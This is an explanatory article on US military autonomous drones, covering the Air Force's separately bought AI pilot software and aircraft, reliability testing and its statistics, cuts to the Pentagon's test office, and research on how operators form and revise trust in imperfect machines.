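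Each drone has two layers of autonomy software. Flight autonomy, which includes the autopilot, keeps the aircraft flying safely. Mission autonomy, or the "AI pilot", takes a basic instruction from a person, such as to patrol an area, and works out the manoeuvres. It then passes commands to the flight software, which moves the aircraft.

Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen* reports that Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the programme, described flight autonomy as safety-critical and tightly coupled to the aircraft. Mission autonomy can move between aircraft. This division partly addresses the worry about sensors and processors, because the code that depends most on a particular airframe stays with it. But an AI pilot still can't react to an enemy aircraft that the drone's sensors haven't detected.

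The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is the standard that connects the aircraft to the AI pilot. The government owns the standard, and companies can write their own software to fit it. Taylor (2025), in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*, reported that the Air Force uses A-GRA to define clear interfaces between the aircraft and the AI pilot. According to the project's own page, Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the goal is to move autonomy software between aircraft "in hours rather than months".

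In June 2026 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril, a defence technology company, to supply the aircraft, after inviting all five original bidders to compete again. For mission autonomy, it set up a pool of six companies and paid three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, to develop their software for six months. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, the Air Force will keep one or two of the three for another six months. By summer 2027 it will choose a single supplier, whose software must by then be good enough for first operational use.

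Anduril is in both competitions, so it could end up supplying both the aircraft and the AI pilot. Even then, the Air Force would have an interface that let it replace one without the other.

### Licences instead of ownership

The wingman programme departs from the 2012 remedy because the government owns the architecture but licenses the mission autonomy. A software licence normally leaves the code with the company that wrote it, so if Shield AI's software has a fault, the Air Force may still need Shield AI to correct it.

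The Air Force is relying on competition instead. Its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* says it can buy licences from any of the six companies at any time over six years. It will pay the full fee only if the software meets operators' needs and reflects their feedback. A company that ignored the radio dropout fault would risk losing part of its fee and eventually losing the fleet's business to a competitor.

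That threat works only while a rival has software that is ready to fly. Once the Air Force picks a main supplier, the losing companies will have less reason to spend money keeping their software up to date, and the service could end up depending on one company again. Operators' approval is also an imperfect basis for payment, because pilots may like an AI pilot for its reassuring display rather than its performance. The fee also depends on combat performance, which should help, but only once the drones have been used in combat.

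### What the wingmen have done so far

Early results are good evidence that the interface works. A speaker on a panel recorded in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* said both aircraft went from contract to first flight in less than 18 months, helped by earlier work at the Air Force Research Laboratory. In February 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* announced flight tests of Collins's software on the General Atomics drone and Shield AI's on Anduril's. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* reports that both software suites have since flown both manufacturers' aircraft.

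On one flight, Anduril's drone started under Shield AI's software and switched to Anduril's own in mid-air, according to Open Arsenal. Engineers had presumably prepared both packages beforehand, so the flight doesn't show how long a new company would need to get its software working on an unfamiliar aircraft. The military would need to know this if its main supplier disappointed.

The tests have become more demanding since then. In November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Shield AI's software had flown the drones in formation and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. In December, Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reported that four drones were taking part in their largest evaluations to date.

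None of this yet shows that buying vehicles and software separately makes people more willing to rely on a drone. Squadrons don't have the drones for operations. The benefit the Board had in mind would come later, when an operator reports a fault and somebody fixes it in weeks instead of years.

### How the Army's helicopter and drone teams failed

An Army programme shows that a lot can go wrong before code ownership matters. From about 2016 the Army put Shadow surveillance drones and Apache attack helicopters in the same squadrons and trained them to fight together. An Apache crew could watch the drone's video in the cockpit and take control of the drone. The Army gave up on the pairing in 2025. Steckler, who served in one of these squadrons, describes the effort in *Army Aviation's Wasted Decade* (2026).

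The Army chose the Shadow largely because it was familiar, available and cheaper than an armed drone. But the Shadow took off too slowly to keep up with Apache crews, who could launch at a moment's notice, and it couldn't fly in winds that Apaches handled routinely. It was so loud that people compared it to a flying lawnmower. The squadrons practised flying undetected from rough ground, but the Shadow needed a proper runway. Basic oversights in things like antenna placement made the cockpit connection faulty, so busy helicopter crews didn't much want to use it. Some squadrons left their Shadows behind when they deployed to the Middle East.

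Those squadrons may well have judged their drones correctly. Government-owned software might have helped with the cockpit connection, but it couldn't have made the Shadow quieter or shortened the runway it needed. The fundamental mistake was choosing the Shadow for that job, and a published interface doesn't prevent such mistakes.

Steckler writes that junior leaders had no clear way to give candid feedback, and that when mid-ranking officers questioned the project, their superiors blamed poor leadership or lack of effort. Units learned to report progress. Steckler's squadron was the first to qualify Apache and Shadow crews together at the Army's highest level of aerial gunnery, but only in training it had arranged around the drone's limits. In 2021 the squadron was named the top battalion in Army aviation.

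Steckler concludes that the main problems were culture, talent and feedback, and that better purchasing won't solve them. This is one officer's account, though two colonels' recollections support parts of it. The account also points to a weakness in the wingman programme's fee, which pays companies according to operators' feedback. The fee will do little good if operators have learned that criticism hurts their careers.

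### Who answers for a fault

One big advantage of a prime contractor is that everyone knows which company to call when a drone crashes. With separate suppliers, the aircraft and software companies can blame each other, and a commander may have to decide whether to keep flying before they agree on the cause.

The wingman programme had its first real case on 6 April 2026, when a General Atomics drone crashed in the California desert shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation for the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* notes that the autopilot is part of the flight software and separate from the AI pilot that other companies were developing. Separating the two didn't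 blur responsibility in this case, because the fault lay in one layer and the aircraft's manufacturer had to correct it.

In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the president of General Atomics told Trimble that the company's standard autopilot had logged 9.3 million flight hours. The YFQ-42, a drone wingman, needed a new autopilot that could handle a fighter's hard turns, and it had made only about 43 flights. A squadron commander who trusted the drone because of the company's record would have been relying on hours flown with different software.

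General Atomics corrected its own software and was flying again in about six weeks, which weakens the argument that the government must own software to get it fixed quickly. But the company was competing for a production contract at the time, so it had a strong reason to hurry. A manufacturer whose drones the government has already bought may feel less urgency.

Anduril's aircraft kept flying during the pause, so having a second supplier also protected the programme from the first one's mistake. It is better for a fault to destroy a prototype over the desert than an aircraft in combat, and Helfrich told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash supported the decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk".

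The harder cases will involve both layers. Suppose an AI pilot orders a sharp turn to avoid another drone, but the flight software softens the turn to protect the airframe, and the drones collide. The AI pilot sent a valid command and the flight software applied its limits correctly, so each company can show that its product met its specification. The mistake may be in the interface, if it gave the AI pilot no way to find out how sharply the aircraft could turn at that speed. The government owns that interface, so it would have to help find the cause. Before buying software separately, it needs engineers who can investigate such failures and a contract that requires both companies to hand over their data.

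### When an update makes a familiar drone unfamiliar

Fast updates are the main attraction of buying software separately. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, Helfrich says the software that users receive on the first day is "just the first step". Keeping mission autonomy separate from flight software lets the Air Force change the AI pilot often without endangering the aircraft's basic airworthiness.

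Pilots who fly with a drone learn how it tends to behave, including what it does badly, and they plan around its weaknesses. A software update can make some of that knowledge wrong, so the drone can surprise them even if it remains airworthy.

Suppose an AI pilot can't handle 20 of every 100 missions. An experienced crew foresees 16 of those failures and takes over in time, but the other four surprise it. An update then halves the failures to ten, but they happen in different situations, and the crew foresees only two. Eight failures now surprise the crew, twice as many as before, even though the software fails half as often. This lasts at least until the crew learns where the new version tends to fail, and if updates come every month, the crew might never catch up.

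Changing software suppliers could have a larger effect. Two drones that look identical could be running software from different companies, and one might turn left to escape a missile where the other would turn right. A pilot's experience with one version of the software may not apply to another, so the pilot needs to know which version is aboard.

This is a reason to manage updates carefully, but I don't think it is a good argument for closed code and slow corrections. A service could release urgent fixes immediately and save changes in tactics for the gaps between deployments. It could tell pilots in plain language what the drone will do differently, and let a unit in combat keep the version it knows. Each new version also needs some retesting, and pilots need time to practise with it. The Navy captain who put off an AI-based update while fighting the Houthis may have preferred a system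 whose faults the crew knew to a better one they would have had to learn under fire.

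## What testing can tell a commander

The warship captain who put off an AI update while fighting the Houthis may have wanted to see its test results first. Even if the software had worked in 99% of trials, the captain would still need to know where they took place, what the weather was like and whether anyone had played the enemy. A reliability figure summarises past trials, which may not match the enemy and weather a commander will face on a particular mission.

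### Why a good average can mislead

Suppose a drone completes 99.9% of its missions without jamming and 80% with it. If one mission in ten meets jamming, its overall success rate is 0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 80%, or about 97.9%. Either the 97.9% or the 99.9% would badly mislead a commander about to send the drone into jamming. The unit should expect one failure in five missions, while the overall rate suggests about one in 48.

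The overall figure also depends on what the enemy does. If jamming spreads to half of all missions, the figure for the same drone and software drops to about 90%.

Even the 80% is an average over whichever jammers the testers had. Steckler gives a real example, the Switchblade, a small American drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives on it. Its initial testing was too limited to prepare it for the sophisticated jamming in Ukraine, where it underperformed.

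A test result also applies only to the way people used the system in the test. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to strike. Tests with that operator measure how well the person and the drone perform together, so they would be poor evidence of how the drone would perform if a unit later let it choose its own targets.

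### How many trials a reliability claim needs

Testers can't observe a drone's true chance of success. They can only fly it repeatedly and work out which values the results make implausible. The simplest way to do this is a zero-failure test, which the drone passes only if every trial succeeds.

Call the drone's true chance of success in each trial *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. Now suppose the drone needs a success probability of at least *R*. A drone that falls short of *R* has less than an *R*ⁿ chance of passing. To keep that chance at 5% or below, the testers need:

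*R*ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*R*)

For 99%, the formula gives −2.996 / −0.01005, or about 298.1, so the testers need 299 trials.

| Success probability to show with 95% confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

At ten missions a week, 2,995 trials would take almost six years. The General Atomics drone wingman that crashed in April had made only about 43 flights. Even 43 perfect flights would have shown a success probability of only about 93%.

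The 95% confidence means that a drone below the required standard would pass at most one time in 20. A drone that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of meeting the standard, because that chance also depends on how good such drones usually are.

A drone can exceed the 99% standard and still be likely to fail the test. One that succeeds 99.5% of the time fails half as often as the standard allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If testers allow one failure, they need 473 trials to support the same claim.

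### How autonomy strains the assumptions

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and all have the same chance of success. These conditions are often hard to meet when testing autonomy software.

An engine part may wear out more or less at random, so another flight along the same route provides new information about the engine. A software fault tends to appear whenever a particular situation comes up and to stay hidden otherwise. Suppose testers reach 299 flights by flying 13 routes 23 times each, and the software does almost exactly the same thing each time it flies a given route. The 286 repeats add almost no information, and 13 independent successes show only about 79% reliability.

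Shared software also affects the risk during a mission. If a commander sends 20 drones, each with a 95% chance of success, the average loss is one drone. But if all 20 have the same fault and fly into the same smoke, the commander could lose all of them.

The trials also have to resemble the missions. The drone that fails one jammed mission in five would have a 74% chance of passing a 299-flight test if nobody jammed it. Testers could examine each set of conditions separately, but jamming or no jamming, three kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day or night make 36 combinations. Showing just 90% reliability in each would take a total of 1,044 flights without a failure.

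Enemy soldiers adapt. Once they learn that a drone navigates by camera, they may start making smoke, and the drone's chance of success can fall within a week even though its software hasn't changed.

### Why scripts and range rules get in the way

In 2012, the Defense Science Board described traditional military testing as repeating an action, measuring the response and comparing it with a written specification. This works well for brakes but less well for software that chooses its own plan. Testers can't list every situation the software will encounter, and small differences in wind, light or timing may lead it to choose different plans on two similar runs.

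A scripted test might require a drone to search a valley from north to south. If the drone detects a storm in the north and starts from the south instead, it fails the test, even though it may have made the better choice. Another drone might pass because it never detected the storm.

The task force wanted testers to judge whether a system achieved the mission's goal and whether its decisions made sense. Testers would need a record of what the vehicle detected and a separate record of what was really there. Without both, they couldn't tell a vehicle that avoided a ditch from one that swerved at a shadow and missed the ditch by luck.

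Safety rules on test ranges make it difficult to test how an autonomous vehicle changes its plan. Planners usually set a path in advance and use it to define an area the vehicle must stay inside. If the vehicle leaves the path, the safety team may abort the test or activate a termination system, which often damages or destroys the vehicle. The rules protect people nearby, but they also penalise the vehicle for changing its plan, which is the behaviour testers most need to observe.

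Some test ranges give long-range missiles more freedom by calculating the risk that missile failures pose to people and equipment. The Defense Science Board thought this method would be hard to extend to autonomous vehicles because nobody could model their behaviour well enough. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, has called for more open-air range space and for ranges that testers can quickly rearrange for different scenarios.

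### What simulation, monitors and staged approval add

When testers can't fly enough missions, they can simulate more. A computer can run 100,000 missions with different jammers, winds and routes, and the results might show that a drone gets lost whenever jamming starts in the middle of a turn. Testers can then fly that case for real. But the simulator may contain the same mistakes as the drone. If its designers forgot about smoke, running more simulations won't show how the drone behaves in smoke. DOT&E therefore wants testers to check and update digital models with data from live tests.

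A runtime monitor is a small program that watches the main software while the vehicle is moving and intervenes if the vehicle crosses a fixed limit, such as a minimum height or a line on the map. A monitor with only a few rules is much easier to test thoroughly than the software it watches.

*Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) describes a flight test of a system that decides for itself when to terminate a flight, using satellite positioning and preset boundaries. On a traditional missile range, a person makes that decision and sends the command by radio. In September 2025 the team put the system on a crewed NASA aircraft, which deliberately crossed virtual boundaries. The system issued the right commands, and the flight cost less than half as much as similar tests by traditional methods.

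One successful flight is a start, but by the arithmetic above it can't show high reliability. The system's rules also required it to terminate the flight after a prolonged loss of satellite positioning. That is sensible for a missile, but a drone under the same rule might never finish a test of how well it copes with jamming. A monitor also can't make a vehicle good at its job. It could keep a drone safe by sending it home from every mission, but the drone would then be useless.

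With staged approval, a service allows one function in limited conditions and extends the permission as evidence grows. It might let a drone navigate by itself over empty ground in daylight, then under jamming, and only later with a weapon aboard. Failures in the early stages do less harm. Agte and colleagues make a related point about money and schedules. They tested their termination system outside any missile programme, so they could find faults and try again without delaying one.

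In war, however, a commander short of drones will be tempted to use one outside its approved conditions, where the evidence from the earlier stages may not apply.

### Testing again after an update

Strictly speaking, the zero-failure calculation starts again whenever the software changes. A team that releases a new version every month and wants to show 99% reliability each time would have to fly about ten failure-free missions a day.

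Programmes rely on regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. This is worth doing, and much of it can happen in simulation. But those tests were written for earlier problems, so they can easily miss a failure that the update has introduced. A team that has changed how a drone detects obstacles should also fly it past new obstacles.

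Software upgrades can cause failures even in mature systems. THAAD, the US Army's high-altitude missile defence system, entered service in 2008, and Steckler notes that it was still failing tests after upgrades in 2020.

How much retesting a change needs depends on what it affects. Changing the colours on a map display doesn't justify 299 flights, but new target recognition may require more than that. Someone has to decide how much retesting is needed, preferably someone independent of the company selling the update.

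### From no completed tests to a test manual

The Defense Science Board found in 2012 that no uncrewed autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before reaching the field. When these systems arrived in Iraq and Afghanistan, commanders therefore had little independent evidence about them.

Some later systems went through extensive testing. The Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012 to meet an urgent request, and it flew a year later. According to Steckler, it then spent six years in development and operational and safety assessments before the Navy cleared it for use in 2019. The Navy decided to get rid of it in 2024. A commander who needed the helicopter in 2011 might reasonably have preferred to get a less thoroughly tested one sooner.

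In December 2024 the Pentagon issued DoD Manual 5000.101, which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, and more testing after significant changes. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days.

General test policy has changed more slowly. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared Pentagon policies with good practice in product development. It looked for early involvement of testers, repeated rounds of testing, feedback from users, and digital twins, which are virtual copies of a system updated with data from the real one. GAO found some of these practices in the rules for software and urgent purchases. It found little of them in the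 rules for major programmes and for "middle tier" ones, which develop prototypes quickly, although these programmes account for most spending on weapons. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

### The 2025 cuts to the test office

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the services' operational tests, usually without running them itself, and gives an opinion independent of the people who bought the weapon. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president appoints a civilian director, with the Senate's consent and without regard to political affiliation.

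In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the Pentagon's operational testing office. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the office had 94 staff and would keep 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Hegseth wrote in the memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons.

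The office has since regained some of its posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that its authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The air warfare group went from 14 posts to four, then to six.

The number of programmes under DOT&E oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) notes that the office removed some programmes because they had merged or ended, and the services can still test a weapon without DOT&E oversight. The drop therefore doesn't mean that 92 weapons went untested.

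The loss of expertise may matter more. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office's staff told GAO they were now overseeing more programmes, often outside their fields, and had gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare. Those gaps are a particular problem for autonomous vehicles, because the threat of jamming is a large part of the case for using them. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not identify any that had done so.

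DOT&E's acting director wrote in the introduction to the office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it had continued to provide "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations".

### The 2026 argument over test requirements

In January 2026, the Pentagon went further with an AI strategy that created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless a law imposes them. Under the strategy, the department must also deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their release. That deadline mainly applies to general-purpose models, such as those that help analysts find targets, so it doesn't by itself send untested drones into combat. But it has made an old argument about testing more urgent.

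People who want fewer requirements can point to the cost of testing. Steckler cites a RAND study which found that testing takes 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft. Testing also takes time, and soldiers can die waiting for a weapon as well as from using a bad one. Critics of DOT&E had long complained that it asked for more than the law required. Officials wanted faster tests before Hegseth ran the Pentagon, too. They had asked the task force behind the Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) to find ways to speed testing up.

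Ukraine provides the best argument for faster testing. It has cut the time it takes to test and approve uncrewed systems from one or two years before 2022 to as little as two weeks. When Steckler asked a soldier about the risk of receiving bad equipment, the soldier replied, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, lawmakers called the cuts to the test office "reckless" and said the Pentagon had given no analysis to justify them (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise testing and worries that gutting it would discourage adoption.

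Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, accept much of the case for speed. They think many of the barriers were overdue for removal, and they would make security approval even faster because a model may be out of date before it is approved. But they distinguish security approval, which checks whether software endangers the network it runs on, from an evaluation of whether the software does what its seller claims. They want to keep the evaluation independent and repeat it for each new version.

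Kane and Chaudhry's best example is Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for finding targets. In Army evaluations with results up to 2024, it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. The comparison is useful to a commander because it shows how Maven performs against the analysts who could do the same job. But the figures are two years old, and Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon has no independent way to check whether the gap has closed. Congress authorised a testing sandbox and an evaluation team in the 2026 defence budget law. The Pentagon had set up neither by August, though the deadlines had passed.

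They also argue that skipping evaluation will slow adoption, because operators bypass systems they don't trust. That is plausible, but they don't show how often operators do this. An operator may also trust a badly tested system because it looks impressive, which would be worse.

The Ukrainian soldier's rule works when failures do little harm and are easy to see. A unit that sees a $500 drone drop out of the sky can try another model. But if targeting software picks the wrong building, the unit may never find out, and giving up the software afterward would not help the people inside. Field experience is also a small sample. A unit that gives up on a drone after any failure in its first five flights has about a 41% chance of rejecting one that works 90% of the time.

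The case for dropping requirements is strong for cheap, unarmed drones and weak for expensive aircraft or software that chooses targets. An independent evaluator could clear the cheap drones quickly, but only if it still had people who understood jamming. Congress may also stop the Barrier Removal Board from dropping some requirements. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4697* (2026), a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would write design and safety requirements for autonomous weapons into law. GAO has separately asked whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier programmes.

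### Measuring trust during a test

Testers can also measure what operators think of a system. A common tool is the Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST, which Heather Wojton and colleagues published in 2020. Wojton worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that supports DOT&E.

Operators rate nine statements on a seven-point scale, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Four concern understanding, such as whether the operator knows the system's limits and how it carries out its tasks. The other five concern performance, such as whether the system behaves consistently and rarely surprises the operator. Testers average the scores for each group separately. A crew that scores a drone high on performance but low on understanding may like it without knowing when it will fail.

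Wojton and colleagues tried the TOAST questionnaire on military-affiliated and civilian groups. The answers fell into the two expected clusters, and the scores predicted scores on related measures. This is decent evidence that TOAST measures an attitude, but it doesn't show whether that attitude is justified.

Suppose two crews each rate their trust in a ground vehicle at six out of seven. The vehicle drives well on clear roads and badly in dust. One crew takes over whenever dust appears, while the other leaves the software on and the vehicle goes into a ditch. The crews have identical scores because the questionnaire measures trust in the system in general, even though only the first crew's trust is calibrated.

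Testers could compare each crew's predictions with the results, separately for clear air and for dust. They should also record when operators take over, because an operator can report high trust and still keep a hand on the controls all day.

Operators may also give overly positive answers if they think their superiors want good news, as the Army's helicopter and drone squadrons learned to do. DOT&E has described its new test methods for autonomous boats as a way to contribute to operators' confidence. That is a reasonable hope if the boats work, but a good test should make operators less confident if they don't.

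The danger that makes trust matter is harder to reproduce in a test. The worst likely result on a test range is a wrecked vehicle. An operator who is comfortable letting the software drive there may take over the first time they come under fire.

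## How operators form and revise trust

A sergeant whose unit receives a scouting drone that plans its own routes might first hear about it at a briefing, and by the hundredth mission will know a good deal about how it behaves. Psychologists have studied how trust changes with experience, mostly by giving volunteers imperfect machines to work with. Their experiments help explain why one failure can outweigh many successes, and why people who are told why a machine failed can end up trusting it more than they should.

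### Before the first mission

At the briefing, the sergeant has not used the drone but may already have an opinion of it. Another unit may have complained about it, or an older model may have crashed. Some people are also quicker than others to trust machines in general. *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Lewis, Sycara and Walker, 2018) reports some evidence that this disposition is distinct from trust in a particular system, so someone who likes automation may still distrust this drone. The same review suggests that people in societies that defer more to authority will trust an authoritative-looking machine quickly but forgive its failures slowly, though only a handful of studies have looked at culture and automation.

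A bad reputation can stop soldiers from trying a machine. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) reports that troops have left some robots unused in their boxes, often because they had heard bad things about the robots or thought they looked complicated. The US military sent an armed ground robot called SWORD to Iraq in 2007, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. A bomb-disposal unit, by contrast, named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts, the medal for wounded American troops.

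The soldiers who refused to use SWORD had a good reason, since an armed robot that moves unexpectedly could kill the people beside it. But a unit may continue to distrust a robot after engineers have fixed it, because soldiers who leave it in its box won't see that it now works.

Reputation can also help. *TIP* (2023), a model of trust in teams of several people and several robots, draws on the rating systems of online shops, which let buyers judge sellers they have never dealt with. The sergeant could likewise learn from another operator's 50 missions. This works best if the other operator flew in similar conditions with the same software.

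### What the first missions reveal

Once the drone is flying, the sergeant can start to judge it directly. Lee and See's model of trust covers a system's performance, its process (how it works) and its purpose (what it is supposed to do). If the drone passes over the same wood three times, a sergeant judging by performance alone might think it is lost. Someone who knows how the route planner works might realise that the trees blocked the camera and the drone is looking from other angles. If the designers built the drone to find vehicles, its failure to spot a soldier on foot is weak evidence of how well it does that job, but a good reason not to use it to look for soldiers.

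Trust depends on predictability as well as reliability. Lewis and colleagues describe research in which faults did not necessarily reduce trust if people knew about them in advance. An operator who knows that a drone drifts in a crosswind can allow for it. In another experiment they review, faults of varying size reduced trust more than large but constant ones. Distrust also spread from a faulty function to others that the same subsystem controlled, but not to independent subsystems. That is roughly how a sensible operator would respond, because functions that share a component may well share its faults.

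Operators also compare the machine with themselves. In one early experiment, people tended to use automation when they trusted it more than their own skill, and to take manual control when they didn't. The pattern did not appear in a later experiment with a more automated system. If it holds for drones, an expert pilot might leave route-planning software off while a novice with the same opinion of the software turns it on, and both could be right.

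Hancock and colleagues pooled studies published between 1996 and 2010 to try to measure which influences on trust matter most. Of the 29 studies they found, 10 provided usable correlations and 11 provided usable comparisons between groups. A robot's performance, which includes its reliability and false alarms, had a correlation of 0.34 with trust, so it was associated with about 12% of the variation in trust (0.34 squared). The robot's other attributes, such as its personality and how close it was, had a correlation of only 0.03. Characteristics of the people and of the environment had correlations of 0.09 and 0.11.

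In the group comparisons, performance had an effect on trust of 0.71 standard deviations, so an average person who worked with the better robot would trust it more than about 76% of the people who worked with the worse robot would trust theirs. However, this estimate comes from just two studies. Sampling error also explained only 3% of the variation in correlations across studies of performance, so performance probably matters a lot in some settings and much less in others.

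Few researchers had studied the operator's own characteristics, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about them, but they may still be important. A follow-up, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, found significant influences on trust among human, robot and contextual factors.

### A model of the first hundred missions

A simple model shows how trust might change as the sergeant's experience grows. It represents trust as a number between 0 and 1:

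trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds to *a* and each failure adds to *b*. These two values define a beta distribution, which describes a person's uncertainty about a probability, and the formula gives the distribution's average. Starting with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 puts trust at 0.5, which suits a sergeant with no opinion. A good reputation would raise the starting value of *a*.

Suppose each success adds 1 but each failure adds 5, because bad experiences make a stronger impression. The drone succeeds on its first 18 missions, fails on the 19th, and never fails again.

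| Point in the drone's service | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first mission | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| After 18 successes | 19 | 1 | 0.95 |
| After the failure on mission 19 | 19 | 6 | 0.76 |
| After mission 100 | 100 | 6 | 0.94 |
| After mission 114 | 114 | 6 | 0.95 |

The sergeant's trust reaches 0.95 after 18 successes, but after one failure it takes another 95 successes to return to that level. If the failure had counted for only 1, trust would have dropped to 0.90, and 19 successes would have restored it.

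Failures also reduce trust less as operators gain experience. A second failure on mission 101 would reduce trust from 0.94 to 0.90, a much smaller drop than after the first. This is one reason to be careful about when a unit first uses a new drone on a difficult mission.

### What Guo and Yang found

The weights in that example are illustrative. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, estimated weights from data on 39 people in a study whose participants had an average age of 24. They steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' pictures for threats. They could see only one of the two displays at a time, so they had reason to rely on an automatic threat detector, which was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Each person completed 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after every one.

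Guo and Yang fitted the starting values of *a* and *b* and the weights for success and failure to each person. For most people, a failure weighed more than a success. Participants also tended to start with a favourable view of the detector.

To test the model, Guo and Yang predicted each person's trust using what they had learned from the other 38 people, the person's first ten ratings and one further rating every ten trials. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the earlier models, because Guo and Yang removed the information about people's behaviour that those models normally use. The new model's error grew to 0.085 when people gave a rating only every 25 trials, and a busy operator may not want to stop even that often.

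Most participants behaved roughly as the model predicts, but some people's trust swung up and down. Four of the 39 almost always reported very low trust, whatever the detector did. If some operators in a unit are like those four, a long run of good missions may do little to raise their trust.

The model has an awkward implication for calibrated trust. If a drone's reliability stays at *r*, and successes and failures have weights *w*ₛ and *w*𝒻, trust eventually settles at:

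*r* *w*ₛ / (*r* *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*𝒻)

If an operator gives each failure five times the weight of a success, trust in a drone that succeeds 95% of the time settles at about 0.79. For trust to settle at 0.95, the drone has to succeed about 99% of the time. More experience doesn't close the gap between trust and the drone's actual success rate, because the operator keeps giving failures too much weight.

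If the sergeant expects only 79 successes in the next 100 missions, the sergeant is wrong. But someone who gives a trust rating of 0.79 may be thinking partly about how bad a failure would be, which is separate from trust under Lee and See's definition.

### Where the model breaks down

In the model, the order of successes and failures does not affect the final level of trust. A failure on the first mission followed by 99 successes gives a trust level of 0.94 at mission 100, as does a failure on mission 19. But trust would fall to 0.14 after that first failure, and the sergeant might then switch off the route planner and never see the 99 successes.

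Experiments with robots also suggest that the timing of failures matters. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, tested people in difficult driving scenarios where the robot's autonomy became unreliable at different points. The drops in reliability changed people's trust, when and how often they switched modes, and how they rated their own performance. Participants' trust was more closely tied to their own actions than to the robot's performance, which is a problem for any model of trust that counts only the robot's successes and failures.

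In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (2013), Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues measured trust during the run as well as at the end. They found that ratings at the end did not show the trust people had lost after early failures. Trust also had inertia, meaning that it lagged behind changes in the robot's performance. Nearly all the studies that Hancock and colleagues pooled asked people about trust only once, after they had finished, so they could easily have missed a period in which participants were ready to switch the robot off.

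Lewis and colleagues describe another experiment with a similar lag. Under continual faults, trust reached its lowest point only after six trials, then gradually recovered even though the faults continued, perhaps because people learned to work around them. In the simple model, by contrast, repeated failures with no successes would keep pushing trust down.

The model also treats all failures alike. Small faults had little effect on trust in that experiment, while people took longer to recover from large ones. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) found that people's views of a robot they worked with depended on the type of failure, the sequence of failures and whether the robot showed that it had registered them. The model might therefore need to weight a missed turn differently when the drone announces the error than when it carries on as normal.

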